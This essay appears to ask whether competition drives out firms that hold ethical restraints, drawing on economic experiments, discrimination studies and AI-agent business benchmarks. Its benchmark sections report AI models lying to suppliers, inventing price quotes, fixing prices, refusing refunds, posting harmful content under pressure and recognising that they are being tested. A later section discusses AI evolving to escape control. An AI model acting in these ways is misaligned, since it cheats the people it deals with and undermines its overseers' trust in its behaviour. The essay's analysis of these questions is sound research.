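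Laboratory evidence is more favourable to Dewatripont and Tirole. They cite a 2015 experiment by Bartling, Weber and Yao in which sellers set their own prices and chose between a cheap product whose pollution harmed people outside the market and a more expensive clean one. The experimenters found that more competition "does not diminish the degree of concern" for those people. But sellers in a laboratory have no investors to satisfy and no debts to pay, so the experiment tests whether competition changes people's choices while they can still afford to be ethical. Dewatripont and Tirole expect no change in that situation.

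Another experiment, by Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), tested replacement logic without a market. Participants deciding alone could take €10 or give it up to save a mouse's life. In another version, participants made the same choice in groups of eight, and giving up the money saved a mouse only if all eight did so. Many more people took the money in the group version. Like the doctor whose colleague already writes false notes, each person in the group could expect to lose something by refusing and probably change nothing.

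Dewatripont and Tirole also cite Bartling and Özdemir (2023), who found that replacement logic has less influence where there is a strong social norm against the conduct. If most people in the insurance business would be ashamed to deceive claimants, a manager may therefore find it harder to say that someone else would do it anyway.

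## Whether ethically restrained AI agents earn less

Competition can eliminate a firm for its honesty only if honesty lowers its profit. The insurance example assumed a cost of 2% of revenue, but a real rule could cost more, less or nothing. Researchers have begun to study this by having AI agents run simulated businesses and recording the agents' earnings and behavior. Deception is profitable in some of these markets and loses money in others.

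### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses, tests them in *Vending-Bench 2*. Each agent manages a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day for the location. It has to find wholesalers online, negotiate with them by email, stock the machine and set prices. Some wholesalers overcharge, try to change the deal or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

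The instructions tell the agent to maximize its profits and say that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. In a second version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can write to each other and trade, but each is scored on its own balance.

Models often misremember prices, so not every false statement is a lie. Andon Labs (2026), in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

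The table shows average balances for agents running a machine alone, and the conduct seen in either version. Opus is one of Anthropic's Claude models, the GPT models are OpenAI's, and Grok is from one of Elon Musk's companies.

| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---:|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, joined price cartels, ignored refund requests |
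| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented quotes, paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, paid refunds, took part in price cartels |

The two models that did not lie to suppliers rank first and last by balance. They average about $11,500, compared with about $11,300 for the five that lied, so there is no sign in the table that lying helps. But with only two honest models, one new release could change the comparison.

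GPT-5.5 earned less than Opus 4.7 when each worked alone, but it beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Both received hundreds of refund requests there, and GPT-5.5 paid them all while Opus 4.7 paid none. *What happens when AI runs a store*, an article in the technology newsletter Sources, calls GPT-5.5 "basically clean" and attributes its win to its lower prices. Arena customers nearly always buy the cheapest drink, so the money Opus 4.7 saved by cheating helped it little while a rival charged less.

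GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol depends partly on whether computing fees count as a cost. A simulated year takes $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol. If the machine's owner had to pay these fees, Astra's lead would shrink from about $1,090 to about $380.

### Skill and scruple

*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 earned much less than earlier Opus models. Andon Labs also found that it showed none of the deception seen in other recent Claude models, although it still fixed prices with rivals. Its honesty may have reduced its earnings, but the models differ in other ways too, so honesty may explain a small part of the gap.

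But Opus 4.8 also made mistakes that don't follow from being honest. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for an overpriced membership. It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced a Coke well above its competitors' prices and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped.

A setting unrelated to ethics also had a large effect on earnings, which supports the same reading. When Andon Labs lowered Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from "Max" to "High", the model earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7. The company suspects that long reasoning had filled the model's working memory, so the model had to condense its records more often and lost more information about the business.

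Opus 4.8's weakness in negotiating prices may have resulted from its honesty. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and some of that difference could come from the quotes that Opus 4.7 invented. Opus 5.5 also lied about a price. It was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda, and the supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus 5.5 then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price, which was 26% less than Opus 5.5 had been paying. The second supplier might have agreed to $1.00 without the lie, but nobody reran the negotiation to check.

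Opus 5.5 finished with $1,947 less than Opus 5, but price-fixing cannot explain the difference, because it comes from runs in which each model worked alone and had no rival to collude with. The models did behave differently in the Arena games, where they had rivals. Opus 5 tried to fix prices in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered doing so about thirty times but always decided against it.

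Refunds give a better estimate of the gap because their dollar amounts are known. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 across six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Refusing refunds can have saved Opus 5 at most about $424 a run. For a machine as profitable as the one Opus 5 ran alone, that would be less than 4% of revenue, close to the 2% assumed for the insurer. The leaderboard lists Opus 5's average balance as $11,182 plus or minus $2,094, so a cost of $424 could easily go unnoticed.

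The larger problem is that none of these agents worked for a restrained firm. All of them had instructions to make as much money as possible, and they behaved differently because their developers had trained them differently. When Opus 4.8 declined to act unethically, it seemed to do so out of fear of the consequences. The older Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics and integrity mattered more to it than short-term gains from collusion. An owner who relies on either motive may lose it with the next upgrade. Twelve days after the post on Opus 4.8, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Anthropic's next model as a step back toward the earlier, deceptive ones.

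Some models also detect that they are being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese article from November, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth on the benchmark. The model recalled the benchmark's paper, including how the simulation calculates sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Such caution lowers earnings, but a firm could forbid deception without asking for this caution.

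### A market where harm loses money

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) puts ten models in a market that rewards attention. In each round, an agent reads about a real news event, picks a meme (usually a joke image) and chooses an online community to post it in. Posts earn karma, the platform's points. Some memes are harmful, for example because they dehumanize a group or present an invented claim about a public figure as fact. Agents are warned in their instructions that moderators may remove such posts.

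Each of the ten models played under two conditions, one with low pressure and one with a threat of removal from the market if it earned too little. All ten chose harmful memes more often under the threat, by about 15 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61%. Under the threat, the models chose harmful memes at the higher rate from the start, rather than drifting towards them as they lost karma.

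They would mostly have done better without it. In a tournament between all ten agents, the three that chose the fewest harmful memes finished in the top three.

| Place | Model | Karma | Harmful choices |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Qwen3-235B | 74,309 | 21.7% |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 | 71,752 | 21.7% |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68,781 | 23.3% |
| 4 | Mistral Large | 54,465 | 50.0% |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | 53,231 | 29.2% |
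| 9 | Gemma3-12B | 39,939 | 87.5% |
| 10 | Gemma3-27B | 32,465 | 91.7% |

Differences in skill also confound this ranking. The two Gemma models at the bottom are much smaller than the leaders and might have finished there even with harmless memes. Sakib and colleagues also compared each agent with itself. They replaced every harmful choice with that agent's average result from high-quality jokes, and found that nine of the ten agents would have ended with more karma. Gemma3-27B would have gained about 25,000.

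However, this result depends largely on the payoffs Sakib and colleagues chose. They gave harmful memes the highest base value in 70% of the events, but had moderators remove 30% of them, which made harm the worse choice on average in every event. Suppose a funny meme earns 1,000 karma, while a harmful one earns 1,200 if it stays up and nothing if moderators remove it. The harmful meme then earns 840 on average if moderators remove 30% of harmful memes, and 1,080 if they remove 10%. It does better than the funny one whenever they remove fewer than one in six.

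The results are also mixed when each model's earnings with and without pressure are compared. All ten models chose more harm under pressure, but six earned a lower return on their investment and four earned a higher one. GPT-5.1's return fell from 351 to 55 on Sakib and colleagues' scale, while Gemma3-12B's rose from 166 to 421. Chance removals and better choices of community could both have contributed.

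MemeEconomy is more informative about adaptation than about the cost of restraint. It shows that agents under pressure may turn to harmful behaviour even when it loses money. The owner of a restrained insurer could make the same mistake after a bad year by dropping an honesty rule that was paying for itself. Selection would then favour rivals that kept their honesty rules.

Punishment did not seem to correct the error. Agents chose a harmful meme 63% of the time in the round after a post was removed, compared with 35% after a clean round. Some of that gap probably arises because the agents that choose harm most often also lose the most posts, so they account for many of the rounds that follow a removal. The figures therefore don't prove that punishment made any agent behave worse. Even if an agent ignores a penalty, its owner still loses the money and has a reason to rewrite the instructions.

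### Where deception sells

Batu El and James Zou found in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) that training language models to win customers or votes made them more deceptive, even when they were instructed to stay truthful. They had the models write competing sales pitches, let simulated customers choose between them, and trained the models on the customers' reactions. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%. When the models wrote election messages instead, their vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%.

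The study does not establish how much of the extra revenue came from deception. Training changes the whole pitch, and some of the new customers may have liked the better writing. Even if lies produced the entire 6.3% rise in sales, a seller that keeps 10 cents of each additional dollar would gain profit equal to only about 0.6% of its original revenue. That could still matter to a firm with thin margins.

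The simulated customers also never used what they bought, and they could not return a disappointing product, warn anyone or shop elsewhere the next time. Ying and colleagues (2026) likewise found that deception could win contracts for AI agents. After signing, however, a client who gets less than the agent promised may refuse to pay or to hire it again.

Buyers of some products cannot judge quality even after they have paid. George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how this can drive good products out of a market. Buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one will pay only for average quality. Owners of good cars then prefer to keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale and reduces the price further.

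Honest insurers could also earn less than deceptive ones. Suppose half of all policies come with honest claims handling, which costs the insurer $2 per policy and is worth $2 to the customer. If customers cannot tell which policies those are, they will pay at most $1 extra for any policy. The honest insurer then recovers at most half its cost, while the deceptive one collects up to $1 for something it does not provide. If honest insurers become rarer, customers will pay less extra, and the remaining honest insurers will recover even less of their cost.

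### Detection, repeat business and enforcement

These markets differ mainly in what happens to an agent after it has deceived someone. Deceiving a customer pays if

g > d × (F + P)

where g is the immediate gain, d is the chance that the customer finds out, F is the future profit lost if so, and P is the average cost of compensation and penalties. The formula assumes that customers who find out always leave.

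Suppose the insurer has a million policies and handles 50,000 claims a year. The $2 million it could save by misleading claimants comes to $40 per claim. If it makes an economic profit of $5 a year on each policy, and customers would otherwise stay for another eight years, F is also $40, ignoring interest. Without penalties, deception pays unless every claimant finds out. If only one in ten finds out, each discovery has to cost the insurer $400 to cancel the gain. Losing the customer accounts for $40 of that, and the other $360 has to come from compensation and fines.

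Publicity could replace the fines. If each claimant who finds out also puts off nine other customers, the insurer loses $400 in future profit and deception stops paying. But once competition has removed the economic profit, losing a customer costs the insurer nothing, and only penalties can deter deception. Similarly, Thanassoulis's firms with thin margins cheat because they have little profit to lose.

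Vending-Bench has few checks on dishonesty. When Opus 5.5 invented a price, the supplier matched it without asking for proof. According to TechRepublic, agents in the Arena can report misconduct to management, but they receive a standard reply and nothing happens. In one run, Opus 5 worked out that ignoring refund emails would save money and that there was no clear penalty. Although these conditions favor deception, GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, which suggests that differences in skill mattered more than the gains from dishonesty. Among equally skilled agents, those gains could still determine who earns the most.

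Enforcement is stronger in MemeEconomy, where moderators remove nearly a third of harmful posts, and this is enough to reverse which agents profit more. An insurer using the same AI and the same honesty rule could therefore see either result, depending on how closely its regulator watches and how easily claimants can compare their treatment.

AI agents may also make deception easier to prove. Opus 5.5 calculated prices for one negotiation in its recorded reasoning, then shortly afterward told a supplier that these were what its previous distributor had charged. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. If a claimant's lawyer obtained records like these, they would be much stronger evidence than an employee's memory. A firm could respond by deleting the records, unless the law required it to keep them.

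### The experiment that would settle it

In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* let AI models invent businesses and run them in the real world, with customers, courts and competitors that nobody had to design. The 15 businesses included a printer of funeral programmes and a translation service. All of them had lost money, between $18 and $503 each and about $2,700 in total. Ten had made no sales, including the one that lost least, and the other five had made 12 between them. Because most of the agents sold nothing, the trial cannot show whether honest agents sell less.

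A better test would use one model in one market and vary only the instructions. Some agents would be told to maximize profit. Others would get the same instruction plus a rule against deceiving customers and suppliers. A third group could get an unrelated instruction of the same length, in case any extra text affects performance. The difference in profit between the groups would measure the cost of restraint separately from differences in skill.

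The researchers would also have to check whether the agents obeyed the honesty rule, because if they ignored it, equal profits would not show whether honesty reduces profit. El and Zou's models became more deceptive despite instructions to be truthful. But TechRepublic describes a test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested.

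The test would need many runs, because luck affects the balances so much. If the balances had a standard deviation of $2,000 between runs, researchers would need about 350 runs with the rule and 350 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a cost of $424 at the usual 5% significance level. At GPT-6 Sol's fee of $104 a run, the 700 runs would cost about $73,000. Detecting a cost of $2,000 would take only 16 runs in each group. Giving both groups the same suppliers, weather and customer requests would further reduce the number of runs needed.

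Repeating the experiment with different penalties and chances of detection would show when honest agents start to earn more than deceptive ones. The experiment should also vary the mix of competitors, because a rule that every agent follows may cost each of them little but could cost a single honest agent a lot if its competitors are deceptive.

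## How fast competition has removed less profitable firms

If honesty costs the restrained insurer 2% of its revenue, its rivals can slowly outgrow it, or losses can use up its capital. Simple arithmetic gives a speed for each process. Data on factories, shops and prejudiced employers give some idea of how fast real markets remove less profitable firms.

### Growing more slowly than rivals

A firm that earns a return r on its capital and reinvests a fraction k of its profit grows at a rate of k × r a year. If two firms reinvest the same fraction but their returns differ by g, their growth rates differ by k × g. After t years, the less profitable firm's size relative to its rival is its starting value multiplied by

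exp(−kgt)

and this relative size halves every

ln 2 ÷ (kg)

years. If both firms reinvest all their profit, so that k is 1, halving takes about 69 years when returns differ by 1 percentage point, 14 years at 5 points and 3.5 years at 20 points.

The formula gives about 35 years for the insurers, whose returns are 8% and 6%. The earlier figure of 37 years comes from adding profit to capital once a year instead of continuously. If both insurers paid out half their profit as dividends, halving would take 69 years.

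Even then, if restrained firms started with half of the market and all insurers reinvested everything, they would have a third of it after 35 years. Their share would fall to 10% after about 110 years and to 1% after about 230.

The formula uses the difference in returns on capital, but the cost of restraint is given as a share of revenue. The two are equal for the insurers, because each has $100 million of capital and $100 million of revenue. A retailer might have the same revenue but only $20 million of capital. A cost of $2 million would then lower its return by 10 percentage points, and its relative size would halve in 7 years. The same cost as a share of revenue therefore reduces a firm's relative size fastest when the firm has little capital compared with its revenue.

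Outside investors can speed this up. If they added new capital equal to 5% of the unrestrained insurer's existing capital every year, the difference in growth would rise from 2 percentage points to 7, and halving would take 10 years. But an insurer can use new capital only if it attracts more customers, and many people renew their policies without comparing prices.

### Running out of money

Insolvency can remove a firm completely. Suppose prices fall until unrestrained firms only just cover their costs. A restrained firm then loses its cost of restraint every year, and its capital lasts

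E ÷ c

years, where E is the owners' capital and c is the cost of restraint, both as shares of revenue. With capital equal to 20% of revenue, a firm lasts ten years if restraint costs 2% and two years if it costs 10%.

| Owners' capital, share of revenue | Cost of restraint, share of revenue | Years until relative size halves | Years until capital runs out |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 2% | 35 | 50 |
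| 100% | 10% | 7 | 10 |
| 20% | 2% | 7 | 10 |
| 20% | 10% | 1.4 | 2 |

The time a firm takes to lose half its relative size and the time it takes to become insolvent both depend on its ratio of capital to cost. Halving comes sooner, but the firm can still serve its customers until it runs out of capital. Insolvency therefore eliminates a firm faster than the loss of relative size does.

The restrained insurer's $100 million of capital would cover losses of $2 million a year for 50 years, but regulators would step in well before then. If it had $32 million more capital than regulators require, as in the earlier example, its capital would fall to the required minimum after 16 years.

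But premiums are unlikely to stay that low for so long, because the unrestrained insurer would be earning nothing on its own $100 million. Its investors would leave, and premiums would recover. If unrestrained firms earn an accounting margin of m, a restrained firm with capital E and an added annual cost of c, all as shares of revenue, can last E ÷ (c − m) years. If m is at least c, its capital never runs out. At the 0.4% margin that American health insurers averaged in 2025, a restrained insurer with capital equal to 20% of revenue could pay for a 2% cost for 12.5 years.

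Debt can turn a low return into a loss even when premiums are normal. Suppose a company earns $6 million on $100 million of capital, like the restrained insurer, but borrowed $80 million of that capital at 8% interest. It owes $6.4 million in interest, so it loses $400,000 in the first year. It borrows more to cover the loss, which raises its interest bill, and the owners' $20 million runs out after about 21 years. An unrestrained company with the same debt earns $8 million and keeps $1.6 million after interest, a normal 8% return on its owners' money.

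### How long unproductive factories last

These calculations assume that firms turn profit into growth at a steady rate. Firms in real industries differ by much more than 2%. Economists usually measure these differences in terms of productivity, the output a firm gets from a given combination of inputs.

Syverson (2012), in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, compares American factories within narrow industries, such as saw blade manufacturing. He finds that the factory at the 90th percentile of productivity in its industry makes, on average, 1.92 times as much as the one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Hsieh and Klenow (2009) found even wider differences in China and India.

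Productivity differences between factories in the same industry could hardly exist if competition quickly removed every firm with a small disadvantage. But these differences are measured at one moment, when a factory near the bottom may be about to close or may have had one bad year. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2018) reports that only about 60% to 70% of a factory's productivity gap remains after a year. At that rate, half the gap disappears in less than two years. An honesty rule can cost a firm as much in the rule's tenth year as in its first, so competition has more time to act on that disadvantage.

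Productivity also differs from profitability. Most data record a factory's revenue, not how many units it makes. Suppose a factory makes 10% more than its rivals from the same inputs and charges 9% less. Its revenue per unit of input is about the same as theirs, so it looks average even though it is unusually efficient. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. They found that efficiency and strong demand both help a producer survive. Earlier research had combined the two and understated the effect of each. The restrained insurer's survival would likewise depend on both the cost of its rule and any customers the rule attracts.

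Decker and colleagues measured how strongly growth follows productivity, using about 2 million yearly observations of American factories between 1981 and 2010. They compared each factory's productivity with the change in its employment over the following year. They counted a closure as the loss of all its jobs, so their estimates cover both shrinking and exit. The table shows how many percentage points faster a factory grew in a year if its productivity was one standard deviation above its industry's average (nearly 1.5 times the average). Young firms are those less than five years old.

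The last column applies these results to a restrained firm. A cost of 2% of revenue lowers measured productivity by about 2%, or roughly a twentieth of a standard deviation. The effect on growth should therefore be about a twentieth of the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in productivity.

| Factories | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | Years for a 2% cost to halve relative size, at the pace of the 2000s |
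|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High-tech, young firms | 13 | 16 | 9 | about 150 |
| High-tech, mature firms | 6 | 5 | 3 | about 460 |
| Other, young firms | 10 | 9 | 6 | about 210 |
| Other, mature firms | just over 5 | just over 5 | just over 4.5 | about 280 |

All of these times are much longer than the 35 years from the simple formula. They are probably overestimates for an honesty rule, because a factory has little reason to hire or fire people over a productivity gap that will soon fade, and would respond more strongly to a permanent cost. The measure also relies on revenue, which hides some of the effect of efficiency, as Foster and colleagues showed. Still, a 2% cost alone seems unlikely to halve a firm's relative size within a few years.

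Selection also became weaker over this period. In the 2020 version of their study, Decker and colleagues report that differences between businesses grew while employment responded less to productivity. Low-productivity factories were also more likely to stay open after 2000 than before. Decker and colleagues infer that it became harder or more expensive for businesses to adjust, for example by hiring and firing. They estimate that by 2010 the weaker response was lowering productivity in high-tech manufacturing by as much as 2% a year. Their factory data end in 2010, so the data don't cover firms that use AI agents.

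American retailing is a more direct example of one kind of firm replacing another. Firms with a single shop had about half of retail sales in 1977 and about a third in 2007, according to research that Decker and colleagues cite, so their sales relative to the rest of the industry halved in 30 years. Nearly all of the change came from the growth of large national chains, which were about 35% more productive. That is a far larger disadvantage for the small shops than 2% of revenue, yet they kept a third of the market. One reason is that people kept opening new ones. Single-shop firms opened and closed about 15 times as often as the chains' stores did, so many individual shops failed while their type of business remained common.

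### Employers who pay for prejudice

The closest historical case to an owner who gives up profit for honesty is an employer who gives up profit out of prejudice. The economist Gary Becker analysed this case in 1957, treating prejudice as a costly taste, as Alchian and Kessel did. Suppose a company has 100 employees and $10 million in revenue, and the market wage is $50,000 for men and $45,000 for equally productive women. An employer who hires only men spends $500,000 more per year than one who hires only women, or 5% of revenue.

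Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske (1998), in *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination*, write the employer's aim, in a version that the economist Kenneth Arrow developed, as making the following as large as possible:

U = P × Y − wₘ × M − w_f × F − d × (F ÷ M)

M and F are the numbers of men and women he employs, wₘ and w_f are their wages, Y is what they produce and P is its price. The last term is his discomfort at employing women, with d measuring its strength, and the other terms add up to his profit. If d is zero, he maximizes profit. Otherwise he stops hiring women while another woman would still bring in d ÷ M more than her wage. He also hires so many men that the last one brings in less than his wage.

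A less prejudiced competitor can hire the women a prejudiced employer turns away and produce at a lower cost. Pager (2016), in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, quotes Arrow's conclusion that in the long run "only the least discriminatory firms survive". Some economists reasoned from this prediction that because the pay gap between men and women had lasted for decades, it must reflect differences in productivity and not prejudice. Their argument works only if competition removes discriminatory firms quickly.

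Becker himself was more careful. As Hellerstein and colleagues explain, he expected competition to end discrimination if customers can buy from many competing firms and enough potential employers are unprejudiced. If competition is weaker but new firms can enter, a single unprejudiced employer may be enough, provided that employer's firm does not become less efficient as it grows. If no new firms can enter, an unprejudiced buyer may take over the prejudiced owner's firm, because it is worth more to someone who will hire the cheaper workers.

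A takeover may not happen if the owner hires men because he enjoys employing them, rather than because he dislikes employing women. Owning the firm then gives him enjoyment as well as profit, so he may want more for it than any buyer would pay. The same distinction could matter for the restrained insurer. If its owner merely feels bad about deceiving claimants, he might sell to someone who doesn't, but if he takes pride in running an honest insurer, he would turn down an offer based on profit alone.

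### Testing Becker's prediction

Hellerstein and colleagues matched 3,089 American factories in 1989 with census records of their workers. If women were paid less than their work was worth, factories that employed more of them should have been more profitable. Becker's theory also implies that this pattern should appear mainly where competition is weak, because prejudiced employers elsewhere could not keep discriminating and stay in business. Hellerstein and colleagues therefore grouped the factories by their share of their industry's output.

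Among the quarter of factories with the largest market shares, a 10-percentage-point higher share of women in the workforce was associated with a profit rate 1.6 percentage points higher. There was no clear relationship in the other three quarters. The link was specific to women rather than common to all lower-paid workers, which makes it less likely that these factories were simply better at controlling wages. But an unmeasured difference in technology could have affected both how many women they employed and how much profit they made.

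Selection should then have helped the factories that employed more women. Hellerstein and colleagues (2002) followed factories with large market shares from 1990 to 1995 and found that those with more women did not grow significantly faster. Factories with few women were also not significantly more likely to change owners.

If each factory had capital equal to one year's sales and reinvested all its profit, the simple growth formula implies that an extra profit of 1.6% of sales would have added about 8 percentage points of growth over five years. In the comparison within the narrowest industries, the estimated effect on sales is −0.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −5 to +4. So the factories with more women probably did not turn all the extra profit into growth, but they could have done so with up to half of it without the study detecting it. A company that owned several factories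 might also have invested the profit elsewhere.

New firms seem to face stronger selection. Weber and Zulehner (2010), in *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, followed 29,935 firms that opened in Austria after 1977. They compared the share of women in each firm about a year after it opened with the industry average. The quarter of firms with the lowest share of women relative to their industry closed about 18 months earlier than firms in the middle, a large difference when the median firm lasted 6.25 years. Firms with an unusually high share of women lasted about as long as those in the middle.

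A firm with five employees can easily have four men by chance, so a low share of women is weak evidence of prejudice in a very small firm. If prejudice explains the closures, the link between a low share of women and closure should be stronger in larger firms, and Weber and Zulehner found that it was. They also looked at firms that opened when unusually few women were taking jobs in their region and industry, since even an unprejudiced employer would then have hired more men. The results were similar but much less precise. They suggest that firms with few women may have closed sooner because employing mostly men was costly, not because prejudiced managers had some other fault.

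Weber and Zulehner cite a pay gap of about 12% between comparable men and women in Austria. If prejudice caused the whole gap and wages made up half of revenue, employing a share of women 30 percentage points below competitors' would cost a firm roughly 1.8% of revenue. That is close to the insurer's 2%, yet it is associated with a lifespan a year and a half shorter. New firms usually have little capital to cover a shortfall, and those in the study had only 11 employees on average, so a new restrained insurer could be in more danger than an established one.

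Weber and Zulehner's model also explains how prejudice can last even if prejudiced firms keep failing. New employers do not know how much their prejudice will cost them, so people with every degree of prejudice keep starting firms. If equal numbers of prejudiced and unprejudiced firms opened every year and lasted 4.75 and 6.25 years on average, prejudiced firms would still make up 43% of the total. Similarly, honest insurers could remain common if people who care about honesty kept founding them.

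Pager measured discrimination directly. In 2004, teams of one black, one white and one Latino man applied in person for jobs at 170 businesses in New York City, with résumés that showed the same education and experience. Pager found 139 of these businesses in a commercial database and checked whether they still existed in 2010, after the financial crisis. Of the 33 that had treated the black applicant worse, 36% had closed, compared with 17% of the other 106.

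If these closure rates continued and nobody opened new businesses, the ratio of discriminating businesses to others would halve in about 16 years. But the rates are based on only 12 and 18 closures. If five of the 12 discriminating businesses that closed had survived, the rates would have been 21% and 17%. Each business met only one team, so some employers may have turned down the black applicant for an unrelated reason, and some prejudiced employers may have gone undetected. Random mistakes like these would usually make the measured difference in closure rates smaller than the true one.

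The difference remained after Pager accounted for business size, industry and sales. She warned that discrimination may still not have caused the closures. Employers who hire on a "gut feeling" may also manage their money badly. In that case, discrimination would help to predict failure without contributing to it, and the restrained insurer's honesty would not expose it to the same risk.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Employers contacted 24% of applicants overall, but contacted those with distinctively black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost. Companies with higher profits per employee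 discriminated less.

That last result agrees with Becker's prediction that prejudice lowers profits, but it doesn't establish which caused the other, since good management could both raise profits and reduce discrimination. The companies that handled their hiring more centrally had much smaller gaps, perhaps because they relied on rules rather than the decisions of individual managers. Becker's theory also allows for the opposite pattern, since a company with a strong market position can make large profits and give up some of them to discriminate, as the factories with large market shares seem to have done.

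All 108 companies had survived and grown very large, yet Kline and colleagues identified 23 of them as discriminating, with an expected error rate of at most 5%. Competition had not removed costly prejudice from the largest American employers more than sixty years after Becker published his theory. The growth formula would predict roughly this result if prejudice cost these companies only a fraction of a percent of revenue.

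### The effects of law and customers

Some of the decline in discrimination that economists might credit to competition could have come from the law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by race and sex in American workplaces, so an employer who discriminates risks legal costs as well as higher wages. Kline and colleagues found smaller racial gaps at federal contractors, which the government holds to stricter standards, and at companies that had faced more discrimination cases.

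The Austrian results are also harder to interpret because Austria banned women from night shifts and some physically demanding work until 2002, although it did not restrict whom private firms could hire by sex. A firm might have employed few women because it ran at night, not because its owner was prejudiced. Weber and Zulehner removed much of this problem by comparing firms within the same industry, but such firms can still keep different hours.

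Customers' prejudice can make competition favor firms that discriminate. If enough white customers avoid shops with black staff, a shop that refuses to hire black workers may earn more than one that treats applicants equally. Kline and colleagues found larger racial gaps in industries where staff deal with customers, such as car dealers and restaurants. But within an industry, jobs with more customer contact did not have clearly larger gaps. They suggest that companies in these industries may share hiring practices that affect all their jobs, so customers' prejudice may not be the direct cause.

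Selection worked against unethical conduct where prejudice did cost employers money, but it would favour such conduct among the insurers, because the honest firm has higher costs. These studies still help to estimate how fast selection works, since losing a dollar weakens a firm equally whether the cause is prejudice or honesty. However, legal penalties probably made discriminating firms fail sooner, while penalties for deception would hurt the honest insurer's rival. An honest insurer might therefore last longer than a prejudiced employer with the same extra costs.

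Employers in the Austrian study also changed their behavior. Among the firms that survived for five years, those that started with the lowest shares of women increased them the most. Some of these employers may have corrected a mistaken belief about how much women could contribute to the firm, so an owner who knowingly gives up profit to be honest might continue for longer.

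## Whether AI would make selection faster

Economists measured how fast selection worked in American factories in the 2000s, before firms could use AI agents. At that pace, a cost of 2% of revenue would take 150 years or more to halve a firm's relative size. Some researchers expect AI to speed up selection, and expect selection to favour agents with few scruples. Their critics answer that people will still choose which AI to keep.

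### The evolutionary argument

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the best-known case that natural selection applies to AI systems. He used three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, some leave more descendants than others, and descendants resemble their parents. None of these conditions is specific to biology. As the philosophers Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three, because many systems exist, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones.

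Competition then weakens the safeguards. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents they can get, and he thinks these "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". He argues that an agent told never to break the law will generally do worse than one told not to get caught, because the second has more options. He also expects generations of AI to pass in minutes rather than the decades that human generations take.

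An agent gains from extra options only if it uses them well. In the MemeEconomy market, nine of the ten agents would have earned more by skipping the harmful memes. But an unrestrained insurer could learn when deception is profitable, and Hendrycks's argument would then apply to it.

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two of their reasons for expecting such systems to be hard to control. The first is that any imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The second is that developers select AI for intelligence, which might help it escape control, whereas farmers bred animals for traits that do not help them escape.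 AI could also evolve faster than organisms, since it can pass on what it has learned and improve by design instead of waiting for a beneficial mutation.

### What breeders select for

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. Dogs meet them too, yet people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and they consider AI domesticated in this sense. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and letting them compete. They think selfishness evolves when nobody controls reproduction, and they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems copying themselves without supervision could be a grave danger.

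They also doubt that markets select strongly between separate lines of AI. Companies borrow from each other, so a useful trait can soon appear in every line and give none an advantage. Fast copying can therefore replace elimination. For example, if an insurer can adopt its rival's successful instructions within a week, those instructions can spread without the insurer going out of business.

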